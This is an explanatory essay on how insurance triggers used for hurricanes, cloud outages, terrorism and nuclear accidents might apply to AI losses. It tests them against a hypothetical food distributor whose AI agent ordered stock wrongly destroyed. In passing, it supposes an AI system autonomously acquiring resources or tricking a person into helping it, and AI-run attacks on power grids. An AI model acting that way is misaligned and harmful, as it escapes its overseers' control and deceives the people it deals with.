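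The money for a catastrophe bond is in place before any disaster. Usually the sponsor, the party buying protection, sets up a company called a special purpose vehicle, which sells the bonds to investors and puts their money in safe assets. Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) explains that this protects the sponsor and the investors from each other's bankruptcy. The sponsor pays a regular premium, which the vehicle passes to the investors along with the interest on their money. When the bond matures, the investors get their money back, minus anything the vehicle has paid the sponsor because the bond was triggered.

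The Chicago Fed gives the example of Mariah Re, a vehicle that held $100 million from investors in a US Treasury fund. The sponsoring insurer paid $6.25 million a year for the arrangement. Jamaica's arrangement differed slightly because the World Bank issued the bond itself and separately agreed to pay Jamaica whatever the investors lost.

### Beryl and Melissa

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024 and caused about $200 million of damage, or 1.1% of the country's annual output, but Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing. The bond pays only if a storm crosses a box on the map and its pressure there is at or below the box's threshold. According to the early analysis by Artemis, Beryl crossed two boxes with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, but its pressure near the island was between 959 and 965. The nearest box that it missed had a threshold of 960, so a slightly different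 course could have triggered a payout.

Accounts differ on how close Hurricane Beryl came to triggering Jamaica's catastrophe bond. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had tracked 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Robert Muir-Wood of the risk modeller Moody's put the gap at only "one or two millibars" in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). The readings in Artemis fit Meenan's figure better.

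CVF-V20 (2024), a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, objected that such "hard and specific" conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Fortune that the parameter "isn't the fine print, it is the print". His colleague George Richardson added that a bond costs more if it pays out more often.

Jamaica suffered a loss from Beryl, and its catastrophe bond paid nothing. Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, argues that this was not basis risk, because the bond was designed for rarer storms. It had a modelled 2.34% chance of paying in any year, which corresponds to a storm that comes about once in 42 years. Beryl was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, so storms like it come about once every five years. Jamaica also received $26.9 million from a Caribbean insurance pool and could borrow another $207 million, while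 the disaster cost its government between $85 million and $200 million.

Meenan is probably right that the trigger worked as its designers intended, but he can say so only because they had written down how rare a storm they wanted to cover. If the buyer of an AI bond does not specify the size and kind of loss it wants covered, nobody will be able to tell whether a disappointing result means the trigger was faulty.

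Hurricane Melissa, the most powerful storm ever to hit Jamaica, made landfall in October 2025. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) records that the bond's agent confirmed a full payout nine days later, and You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* notes that Jamaica had the $150 million by December. Under an ordinary property policy, the parties might still have been separating wind damage from flood damage at that point. In May 2026, Jamaica obtained $200 million of cover through a new bond.

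### Twenty-four hours without the cloud

The Cumulus Re bonds apply the same method to cloud outages. The reinsurer Hannover Re sponsors them in case a long outage at a large provider leads to claims against many of the insurers it covers. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, helped design the trigger and is the calculation agent. The first bond, in 2024, was for $13.75 million, the second for $20 million and the third, in 2026, for $35 million.

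These bonds use downtime as their index. Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026) reports that the first two would pay if named providers failed to deliver specified services in specified regions for more than 24 hours and the failure also met a severity threshold set for each service. The 2026 bond sorts regions into three tiers with different payout formulas. Artemis understands that the waiting time has also changed, but the new figure is not public.

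On 20 October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of companies. Amazon reported that services were back to normal almost 15 hours after it first acknowledged the problem. But Sharon Haran of Parametrix said in Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) that services were completely unavailable for only about two and a half hours, after which Amazon's repairs greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the users in the region. Some customers may have been offline for more than 12 hours. By any of these figures, the outage lasted well under 24 hours. Haran would not discuss the terms of the Cumulus Re bond, but Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026) confirms that nothing triggered it in its first two years.

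The range from two and a half hours to 15 shows that even "downtime" needs a definition. A service can be down for some customers and slow for others, so the contract has to specify how many failures make an outage. The threshold also depends on the buyer. Artemis' *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix* describes a 2026 product for individual companies with a waiting period of only two hours. With both contracts working properly, an outage like Amazon's could therefore trigger a payout to an online shop but not to a reinsurer.

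The published descriptions of Cumulus Re include no test of why a service failed. A 30-hour outage would apparently count whether the cause was a flood, an engineer or an AI agent that deleted the wrong configuration file. In that sense, investors have already taken on some AI risk without anyone having to define AI. But downtime can't show whether AI caused a loss, because the outage lasts 30 hours in all three cases.

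### Munich Re's agreed error rate

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, in a product now called aiSure. A company that sells an AI model promises its customers a certain accuracy, and if the model falls short, Munich Re reimburses the compensation the company owes them. A company can also insure a model that it uses itself. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic, working with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million of such cover. The article's examples of possible promises are that a fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions and that an inspection system will catch 95% of defects.

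To set the threshold, the insurer needs to know how the model performs on new data. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* gives the example of a model that misclassifies 10% of card transactions in unseen test data. After deployment, the parties compare the model's predictions with what happened. Michael Berger of Munich Re says in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* that the cover applies when an error statistic crosses the threshold, "regardless of what the underlying reason is". The parties therefore don't have to find out whether, for example, criminals have changed their methods or the model is being used on a new kind of customer.

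In a hypothetical example, a seller guarantees that its fraud detector will catch 98% of frauds. Across 1,000 frauds averaging £400 each, the guarantee allows 20 misses, but the detector misses 50. If the seller has agreed to compensate its customer for the shortfall, it owes for the 30 extra frauds, or £12,000, and the insurer reimburses the seller.

This is a measured trigger attached to indemnity cover, since the payment depends on a loss that somebody suffered. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a payout "amounting to the losses incurred". The customer therefore can't profit from a false alarm, which removes one of the two kinds of basis risk. But somebody has to establish the loss and know which predictions were wrong. Cardholders complain about frauds that a model missed, but nobody finds out when a lender's model turns down an applicant who would have repaid.

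Small samples can also trigger a payout by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is exactly 10% and the insurer pays if the measured rate exceeds 12%. The chance of a payout is about one in seven over 200 cases, but practically nil over 10,000. A performance guarantee therefore suits a busy fraud detector much better than a system that makes a few large decisions a year, and Munich Re itself recommends the product for frequent, small losses.

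In one of the company's examples, a bank replaces its property valuers with an AI model, and Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This brings back the causal question, because someone has to judge what a hypothetical valuer would have done, and two real valuers might well disagree. The Royal Gazette's version uses a valuation within 10% of the final sale price as the standard, which only requires comparing the two figures.

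A guarantee for the food distributor's agent would have to specify what its outputs are measured against. The agent wrongly condemned a third of the stock if judged by the dates on the packets, but made no mistake if judged by the dates from the tool. The guarantee would also have to specify whether the disposal order counts as one error or several thousand.

### A catastrophe bond for AI

Munich Re's product is not meant for catastrophes. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds to cover extreme harm, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. Reti, who runs a start-up that quantifies AI risk, and Weil, a law professor, argue that ordinary insurers lack both the data to price such events and the capital to pay for them.

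Their price has two parts. They assume that the investors can expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year, and the developer pays that much to begin with. It then pays four to six times as much again, because investors want a reward for taking a risk that nobody can estimate well:

- 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%
- 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a bond of about $350 million at the higher rate or $500 million at the lower one. Even the larger bond would be only a third the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil call the bond's size a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

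The investors would earn five to seven times their expected loss. Artemis puts the expected loss on Jamaica's 2024 bond at 1.5% a year, and investors earned 7%, a little under five times as much. The AI price is therefore high but not outlandish for a new risk. The 2% estimate is weak because there is no history of losses behind it. If the real chance of a total loss were 10% a year, a 10% coupon would only cover the investors' losses, leaving aside the interest on their money. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers and regulators assume. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger.

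They want each developer's coupon to depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so that careful developers pay less. They also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would probably hit technology shares at the same time, which makes the bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. Regulation is another obstacle. Bermuda's special purpose insurers support about 85% of the world's capacity for this kind of investment, but You explains that they can write only reinsurance, mostly for highly rated insurers and government pools. A proposal from January 2026 would let them deal directly with large companies.

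### Testing the three triggers

Reti and Weil offer three possible triggers and expect the market to choose among them. Under the first, the bond pays when a court awards damages. They accept that this trigger would be accurate but slow. The award might also never come, because defendants often settle, as the insurers in both NotPetya cases did, and a settlement produces no court finding. A developer that needs a court award to collect on its bond has a reason to refuse a sensible settlement or to defend itself half-heartedly. A court may also reject a claim because the developer owed the victim no legal duty, even when nobody doubts that its model caused the damage.

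The second trigger is parametric. The article's example is an AI system that autonomously gains access to resources above a certain threshold. A calculation agent can count dollars or computer chips, but deciding whether the system acted autonomously requires judgement. A reader commenting on the article asked what would happen if the money sat in an account under a human name, or if the AI tricked a person into helping. Those questions concern attribution and intervening acts, and a calculation agent with three days to correct manifest errors cannot answer them.

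The third trigger is an index of losses, which pays when "AI-attributed losses" across the whole industry pass a set total. Catastrophe bonds for storms already use such indices. Mariah Re's investors stood to lose money once insured losses passed $825 million, and the Chicago Fed reports that AIR's estimate had reached $836.6 million, 1.4% over that threshold, by the end of October 2011, after a severe tornado season. Such a narrow margin is tolerable when insurers broadly agree on which claims came from tornadoes, but they have no such agreement about AI. The distributor's £2 million loss belongs in the total if the compiler counts every loss "in any way involving" AI, but probably not if the compiler counts only losses "directly caused by" it. A few hundred doubtful claims of this kind could decide whether investors lose everything.

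The index avoids disputes about which company was responsible, as Reti and Weil say, but not disputes about whether AI was responsible. The same reader pointed out that "you still need to define what damage is AI attributable". An index compiled from paid insurance claims will also leave out losses that insurers have refused to cover under the exclusions of 2025 and 2026, so it could fall while the damage was rising.

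For the near term, they suggest a combined trigger, in which a measured technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. This would stop investors from withdrawing their money if the bond would otherwise expire during the case. But victims would get nothing any sooner, because the money was already in a trust. The combined trigger is also as slow as the court and fails if either half fails. A quicker second step might be a finding by an official, as in some government pools, or by an expert the parties appoint in advance.

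### Three things an AI bond could measure

CVF-V20 lists resistance to manipulation among the standard requirements for a good trigger. The pressure inside a hurricane meets this requirement because nobody in Jamaica can lower it, but AI triggers are much harder to protect because the companies that produce the data often have money at stake.

| Measurement | Who could observe it | Who could manipulate it | What it would miss |
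|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for which an AI service is unavailable | An outside firm that sends regular test requests | The provider, by serving the monitor before its customers | Harm from a service that is running but wrong |
| Error rate after a model update | An independent tester with a secret set of tasks | The provider, if it gets hold of the tasks and trains on them | Rare, expensive errors and faults outside the model |
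| Unauthorised transactions by AI agents | Banks and payment firms, with help from the agents' logs | Customers, by disowning purchases they regret | Orders that a person approved, and harm that involves no payment |

Outage minutes are the easiest to measure, and Parametrix already tracks thousands of software providers. But outage minutes measure only how long an AI system is unavailable. A company that depends on a model for its customer service may well want this cover, but it will pay out for a power cut at the data centre as well as for a fault in the model.

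An error rate is a closer measure of the behaviour that worries people. A tester would run the same tasks before and after an update, and the payout would depend on the difference. The tasks have to stay secret and resemble the customer's work closely enough for the result to be meaningful, which is hard to achieve for thousands of customers at once. If the test counts every mistake equally, a single mistake that destroys a warehouse of food will barely change the error rate.

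Unauthorised transactions are the trigger closest to a real loss, but identifying them takes the most judgement. A bank can see that money has moved, but it can't easily tell whether an AI agent or a thief with a stolen password moved it, or whether the customer had given the agent permission.

All three would have missed the distributor's loss. The service was running throughout. A test of the model alone would have shown no change, because the faulty update was to the date tool, and the shift manager had authorised the disposal.

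### What false payments cost

Suppose an AI bond pays in full if unauthorised transactions by AI agents exceed $1 billion in a month, and that 20 of 1,000 possible years contain an AI catastrophe, in line with Reti and Weil's 2%. The bond pays in 16 of those 20 years. It also pays by mistake in 10 of the 980 ordinary years, perhaps because a criminal gang has made its thefts look like the work of AI agents.

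The trigger pays out wrongly in only about 1% of ordinary years. But ordinary years are so much more common than catastrophes that 10 of its 26 payments (38%) are false, and investors will charge for those as well as the correct ones.

The sponsor could raise the threshold to $2 billion, or keep it at $1 billion and also require a court finding. Suppose 12 of the catastrophes and one false alarm meet the higher threshold. Suppose also that courts would reject all 10 false alarms but confirm only 12 of the 16 real cases, because the other four settle or fail on a point of law. The last column applies Reti and Weil's formula to the total number of payments.

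| Trigger | Catastrophes paid | Catastrophes missed | False payments | Annual coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 16 | 4 | 10 | 13–18% |
| $2 billion | 12 | 8 | 1 | 6.5–9% |
| $1 billion, then a court finding | 12 | 8 | 0 | 6–8.5% |

These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on them. In this example, requiring a court judgment prevents only one more false payment in a thousand years than raising the threshold does, which is too little benefit to justify making every victim wait. The court requirement would compare better if real catastrophes were harder to distinguish from ordinary fraud, because raising the threshold would then exclude more real cases.

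Halving the price also doubles the number of catastrophes for which the bond pays nothing. Jamaica could manage without a bond payout after Hurricane Beryl because it had an insurance pool and a credit line. A company whose other policies exclude AI may have neither.

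## Terrorism and nuclear backstops: certified events and numerical thresholds

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally stopped covering terrorism. Construction projects stalled because their lenders required the insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which commits the federal government to share insurers' losses from an attack once the Treasury Secretary has certified it as terrorism. Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 so that private companies would build nuclear power stations. That act relies partly on numerical thresholds, which a regulator compares with the radiation doses and damage from an accident. The result determines which legal defences the plant's owner can use. Proposals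 for an AI backstop borrow from both laws.

### How TRIA shares the losses

TRIA reimburses insurers rather than victims, and it requires them to offer terrorism cover with their commercial property and casualty policies, though customers may decline it. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), prepared for Congress by its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out the current terms. The government pays only if a certified attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses across the industry. Each insurer first bears a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. Neither insurers nor the government have to pay for losses above $100 billion a year.

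Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in such premiums last year and loses $700 million in a certified attack. It bears the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million.

The Treasury usually has to get some of this money back through a surcharge on commercial policies, and it must collect 140% of the amount the Act requires it to recover. That is probably why the House of Representatives' bill to extend the programme would reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, according to an official estimate in the Congressional Record (2026).

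### What the Secretary has to find

TRIA defines an act of terrorism as an act that the Treasury Secretary certifies to be an act of terrorism, after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. This is circular in much the same way as the Frederick Mutual exclusion, which defined AI as anything that uses artificial intelligence. TRIA's definition can still work because the Treasury Secretary's decision binds everyone, whereas the exclusion was useless because it left the parties to argue about the term.

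The Secretary must also find that the act was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and that it caused damage in the United States, or to certain American aircraft, ships or diplomatic premises abroad. One or more individuals must have committed it as part of an effort to coerce American civilians, or to influence the US government by coercion. They also had to be acting for a foreign person or interest until Congress dropped that condition in 2007.

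Even if an act meets all these criteria, the Secretary can't certify it if it cost property and casualty insurers $5 million or less. The Secretary also can't certify an act committed in the course of a war that Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation claims. Anyone can check whether Congress has declared a war, whereas Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether NotPetya was "hostile or warlike".

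The Secretary's decision is final either way, and the Act bars courts from reviewing it. This gives thousands of insurers and policyholders the same answer, which a series of lawsuits might not. It also means nobody can correct a mistaken or politically convenient decision. Certification settles only whether the event counts, so each insurer still has to decide whether a particular customer's loss resulted from the attack and whether the policy covers it.

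### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013 two brothers set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The surviving brother wrote a note accusing the US government of killing innocent civilians, which suggests that the attack was meant to affect policy. President Obama called the attack an act of terrorism, but the Treasury Secretary never certified it as one.

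The most likely reason is the $5 million threshold. Most of the cost was medical treatment, which health insurers largely paid for, and TRIA does not count their losses. The property and casualty losses appear to have been under $5 million. Insurers also had little reason to press for certification, because the government would have paid them nothing below the industry-wide threshold, which was then $100 million.

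Certification could still have affected shops near the finish line. Businesses that decline terrorism cover often have a policy that excludes "certified acts of terrorism". Because the Secretary did not certify the attack, that exclusion did not apply, and those businesses could claim for broken windows and lost trade as they would after any other explosion. Certifying a small attack can therefore remove cover from some policyholders without releasing any public money.

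An AI backstop could easily have the same effect. If ordinary policies excluded "certified AI events", an official's finding would both activate the backstop and trigger the exclusions. Companies with AI cover would benefit, but those without it would lose any protection their ordinary policies gave them.

No attack since 2002 has led to a certification. APPA, a trade association for publicly owned electric utilities, notes that there have been terrorist attacks in that time but no federal payments under the Act. So nobody knows how long a Secretary would take to decide a difficult case, or how much of the reasoning would be explained to the public.

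### The deadlines in the House bill

TRIA expires at the end of 2027. The House bill to extend it to 2034, H.R. 7128, would also set deadlines for certification. Once the Secretary starts to consider certifying an act, the Treasury would have 30 days to publish a notice and a further 90 days to decide. If there was not enough information, the Secretary could extend the review, but not beyond 365 days after the damage occurred. A certification would be irrevocable.

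Suppose an attack happens on 1 March and the Secretary begins a review on 1 June. The Treasury must announce the review by 1 July and decide by 29 September, or by 1 March of the following year if it extends the period. Under the House bill, if it has not certified the attack by then, it never can. That is harsh on insurers with large losses, but they would know by the deadline whether the attack was certified. The 2021 Lloyd's clauses instead let the insurer withhold payment while a government considered whether to attribute a cyberattack.

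The bill does not require the Secretary to start a review, so if the Secretary never formally considers an attack, no deadline applies. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes the 30 days as running from the attack, which would have closed this gap, but under the bill's text they run from the start of the review. The Treasury would have to explain in its two-yearly report to Congress why it had not certified an act, but only if it had published a notice about that act during the previous calendar year.

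An earlier version of the bill allowed only the 90 days. APPA reports that the Treasury asked for the more flexible timetable. The text published by U.S. Congress shows that the earlier version would also have raised the $5 million certification threshold to $25 million. The later version raises it only to $10 million, starting in 2029. Hermann notes that a House committee voted 49–2 against an amendment that would have cut the government's share of losses from 80% to 70%. The House passed the bill on 29 June 2026 by 373 votes to 15.

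The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, would extend the programme to 2034 and set no deadlines for certification. The Senate passed its measure on 28 September. Hemenway (2026) explained in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the two chambers still had to compromise or adopt one version. In December the House was due to vote on a bill with the Senate bill's title, according to Newsroom America. If that bill keeps the Senate bill's original text, the certification deadlines will disappear.

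A one-year limit would suit bombings better than AI failures. If a model introduced small errors into companies' accounts and auditors took eighteen months to notice, an AI backstop with the House bill's deadline would already have closed. A sensible AI backstop would count the year from discovery, perhaps with a longer final limit.

### Cyberattacks and AI failures under TRIA

The Treasury clarified in 2021 that TRIA can apply to losses under eligible cyber policies. But Naamane gives three reasons why a Secretary might be unable to certify a cyberattack. Stealing data or disrupting a computer system may be neither violent nor dangerous. Many attackers want money and have no wish to coerce anyone. And the damage may occur outside the United States, as when an attack on an American company disables a server overseas.

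NotPetya illustrates the second problem. If Russia meant to destabilise Ukraine, and the American companies were incidental victims, the attack was not part of an effort to coerce American civilians or their government. The Secretary might have had to refuse certification for that reason, even though the losses far exceeded the Act's thresholds.

AI failures fit the Act even less well, because it does not cover accidents. The food distributor's agent was not trying to coerce anyone, and a program probably does not count as an "individual" who can commit an act. TRIA could apply if a terrorist used an AI agent to attack a power grid, but the attack would qualify because of the terrorist's purpose, and the Secretary would have no reason to ask how much the AI system had contributed.

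Naamane recommends that any new federal cyber programme start by defining the type and size of attack it covers. In 2022 the GAO asked two agencies to assess whether the country needed such a programme, but they had not finished by September 2025.

### Who pays under Price-Anderson

Price-Anderson has a broader trigger than TRIA. It provides compensation for any "nuclear incident", which means injury or property damage "arising out of or resulting from" the hazardous properties of nuclear material. The insurance can pay even if nobody intended harm and no official has certified the accident.

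The operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which creates a second layer of roughly $16 billion. Above that, the Act limits liability and commits Congress to consider what further compensation to provide.

The insurance also protects anyone else who may be legally liable for the accident, such as the firm that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve. Victims and insurers can avoid much of the argument over attribution, because the money comes from the same source whichever company was at fault. In the warehouse case, an equivalent policy would cover the model's developer, the maker of the date tool and the distributor together. A customer harmed by their combined system could claim against the policy without showing which of them had failed.

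### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

Congress worried that victims of a serious accident might still lose in court, for example because they could not prove that the operator had been careless. So in 1966 it created a category called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, now decides whether an accident qualifies. As with TRIA, no court can review the decision.

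The NRC's rules contain two tests, and an accident has to pass both. The first, in section 140.84 of the federal nuclear regulations, covers how much radiation or radioactive material escaped, and the second, in section 140.85, covers the harm. An accident passes a test if it meets any one of that test's rows in the table. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the likely biological harm, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year.

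| Test | What the NRC has to find |
|---|---|
| Release | A dose to someone offsite, actual or possible, above 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or other organs, or 60 rem to the skin |
| Release | Contamination above set levels on at least 100 square metres of offsite property |
| Harm | Five or more people offsite who die or enter hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material |
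| Harm | Damage offsite of at least $2.5 million to one person, or $5 million in total |
| Harm | Damage offsite of at least $5,000 to each of 50 or more people, and at least $1 million in total |

The rules also specify what counts as damage. The NRC can include the cost of cleaning property, the loss of its use and the expense of reasonable protective measures such as evacuation. It can act on probable damage without waiting for every claim.

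If an accident passes both tests, the operator and the others covered by its insurance cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. They also cannot claim immunity as charities or public bodies, or argue that the claim is too late if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause.

Each claimant must still prove that the accident injured them and what the injury is worth in money. Passing the first test shows that a dangerous amount of radiation escaped, but not that it gave a particular person cancer.

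### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and many others also left. Insurers quickly began paying evacuees' living expenses. In 1981 they agreed to a settlement of $20 million for economic losses and $5 million for a public health fund.

In 1980 the NRC decided that the accident had not been an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Officials estimated that the highest possible dose to anyone offsite was less than 0.1 rem, or less than 1/200 of the whole-body threshold. The size of the later settlement suggests that the accident might have met the $5 million damage threshold, but this would have made no difference because the accident had not passed the release test.

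The worst commercial reactor accident in American history was therefore not "extraordinary" in the legal sense. The threshold worked as intended, because the category removes defences in cases where radiation has probably hurt people outside the plant, and by the official estimates it had not. Insurers paid the evacuees even without the designation.

About 2,000 people eventually sued over cancers and other illnesses. The courts chose ten plaintiffs as test cases, and in 1999 the Third Circuit upheld judgment against all of them. Cancer has many causes, and a tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other, so the plaintiffs had to show how much radiation each of them had received. Their experts tried to estimate this from evidence that included damage to nearby trees and chromosome tests on blood taken many years later. The courts excluded much of this evidence as unreliable, and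 the rest could not establish a high enough dose for any of the ten. The other claims also failed in the end.

A different decision by the NRC might have helped the 42 plaintiffs who sued in Mississippi because the time limit in Pennsylvania had passed. The Third Circuit held in 1996 that they were too late, and the special category can remove a time limit of that kind. A different decision would not have supplied the proof missing from the other plaintiffs' claims. Those plaintiffs would have had a much stronger case if doses had been high enough to qualify, but only because of the doses.

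### Proposals for an AI backstop

The most developed recent proposal for an American AI backstop is in CSIS's 2026 report on insurers' retreat from AI. The report recommends that Congress prepare a layered system, modelled on Price-Anderson, for a failure in a widely used AI model that causes losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurers and developers would bear the first losses, an industry-wide pool would pay the next, and the government would backstop both. CSIS takes its figures from a July 2026 report by 37 co-authors from insurers, brokers, AI developers and research groups. That report suggested about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

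CSIS prefers this structure to TRIA's because the industry would keep more of its own money at risk. The July report had warned that TRIA works in practice as a subsidy and cited evidence that it encourages carelessness. CSIS also wants Congress to wait to activate the backstop until the government has built a database of AI incidents, because nobody can sensibly size each layer without records of losses.

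CSIS says Congress must specify "a defined category of foundation model failure", a threshold for total losses, and an official to certify the event. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products. CSIS does not propose a definition, an amount or an official, though it notes that the Treasury Secretary certifies events under TRIA. It warns that without clear answers, litigation over the trigger could take up the programme's first decade.

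The CSIS backstop takes its funding structure from Price-Anderson and its trigger largely from TRIA. The trigger is harder to adapt. Suppose the date tool that gave wrong dates to the food distributor's agent had the same fault in 3,000 warehouses, and each lost £2 million of stock. The £6 billion total would probably meet any plausible loss threshold. But the tool produced the wrong dates, and the model only failed to detect them. If "foundation model failure" means that the model itself malfunctioned, the backstop might pay nothing. If it also covers a failure to detect bad information, almost any large data error at companies that use AI could qualify.

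*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear category more directly. Developers of the most advanced models would carry strict but limited liability for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to insure against that liability. Including near misses makes sense for a regulator that wants to learn from them, but a fund that has to pay claims would need a figure for "catastrophic" and a way to decide what could "easily" have happened.

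The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed a simpler trigger for a separate federal cyber programme in a submission to the Treasury. The government would pay once insurers' total losses passed a set amount, with no need to classify an attack as terrorism. The programme would apply to risks that cyber policies already cover, so it would use those policies' definition of a cyber loss. An AI version would need AI policies with reasonably consistent wording, but the present ones differ on whether what counts is a model's error, its output or merely its involvement. Under an AI backstop based on the present policies, one insurer could report a claim that another left out, as with an index of AI-attributed losses.

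The Foundation distinguishes terrorism insurance, which had disappeared by the time Congress acted, from cyber insurance, which companies could buy but only in limited amounts because insurers feared many simultaneous claims. AI insurance has both problems. Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies, and the remaining specialist policies have low limits, partly because one model may serve thousands of customers.

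### Are the fears exaggerated?

The American insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS's summary, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Several insurers began selling explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without government help, which gives some support to that expectation.

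The cyber precedent is less encouraging than it sounds. CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies cites a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, while American cyber insurance claims were about $3 billion in 2023. The figures are from different years and the insurance total leaves out foreign insurers, but they suggest that insurance pays for a small part of the damage. Even if a market emerges, as Abraham and Sharkey predict, it could be far too small to cover a catastrophe.

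CSIS replies that three of its four recommendations would improve information and verification, which would bring forward the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect. It adds that if they are right, the backstop would never be triggered and would cost nothing. The first point is persuasive, but the second is hasty, because a backstop can change behaviour even if it never pays. TRIA has never paid a claim, yet Naamane found that it has helped to keep terrorism insurance available and that without it insurers would probably limit cover or leave some markets. An unused AI backstop might have the same benefit, but it might also encourage insurers and developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid, which is CSIS's criticism of TRIA.

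### Why reactors are easier to define than models

The United States has fewer than a hundred operating power reactors, each with a known operator and an NRC licence for a particular site. The site boundary separates the operator's own losses from the public's, and the rules on extraordinary nuclear occurrences count only doses and damage "offsite". Instruments outside the boundary can measure radiation, and scientists know the normal background level. Reasonable people can disagree about whether 20 rem is the right threshold while agreeing on what it measures.

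An AI model may run in thousands of companies at once, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions. If the developer has published the model, anyone can copy and alter it, and there may be no list of users. An AI system also has no single site. When the distributor's agent ordered the disposal, the model was probably running in a data centre owned by another company, the faulty tool belonged to a third company, and the food was in the warehouse.

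Few companies develop the most advanced models. A bipartisan draft bill described by CSIS would put companies that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue under the oversight of a federal AI centre. Congress could therefore identify the members of an industry pool and have one body certify events. But a pool with so few members would be fragile. If five developers had to provide $20 billion, each would owe $4 billion, compared with about $160 million per reactor in the nuclear pool. The developer whose model caused the disaster might be bankrupt by then, which would leave the other four to provide the full $20 billion.

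Even a regulator would have no single quantity to measure. An AI system can delete records, give dangerous advice, approve a fraudulent payment or steer a robot into a visitor, and the only common unit for these harms is money. Crossing a dollar threshold would show that the losses were large, but not that AI had caused them.

However, individual AI claims may sometimes be easier to prove than those at Three Mile Island, where plaintiffs could not trace their illnesses to the reactor even though radiation is easy to measure. A company that loses files may have a log showing which AI agent deleted them and when.

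## Self-driving cars: time windows, "driving itself" and shares of fault

Cars with automated driving features keep such logs, and American carmakers use them thousands of times a year to check whether the software was on before a crash. The American road safety regulator counts a system as involved if it was on within 30 seconds of impact. Britain's motor insurance law instead uses a test of cause, and in 2025 a jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash by percentages. These three approaches can produce different results for the same crash.

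### Engaged within 30 seconds

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version of its rule, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to two kinds of technology. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Companies must report a serious crash on a public road if either kind of system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.

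NHTSA gives a company five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the vehicle has an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash after which any vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that figure, they must be reported only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. For minor damage, NHTSA therefore relies on who hit whom, which is easier to establish than what caused the crash.

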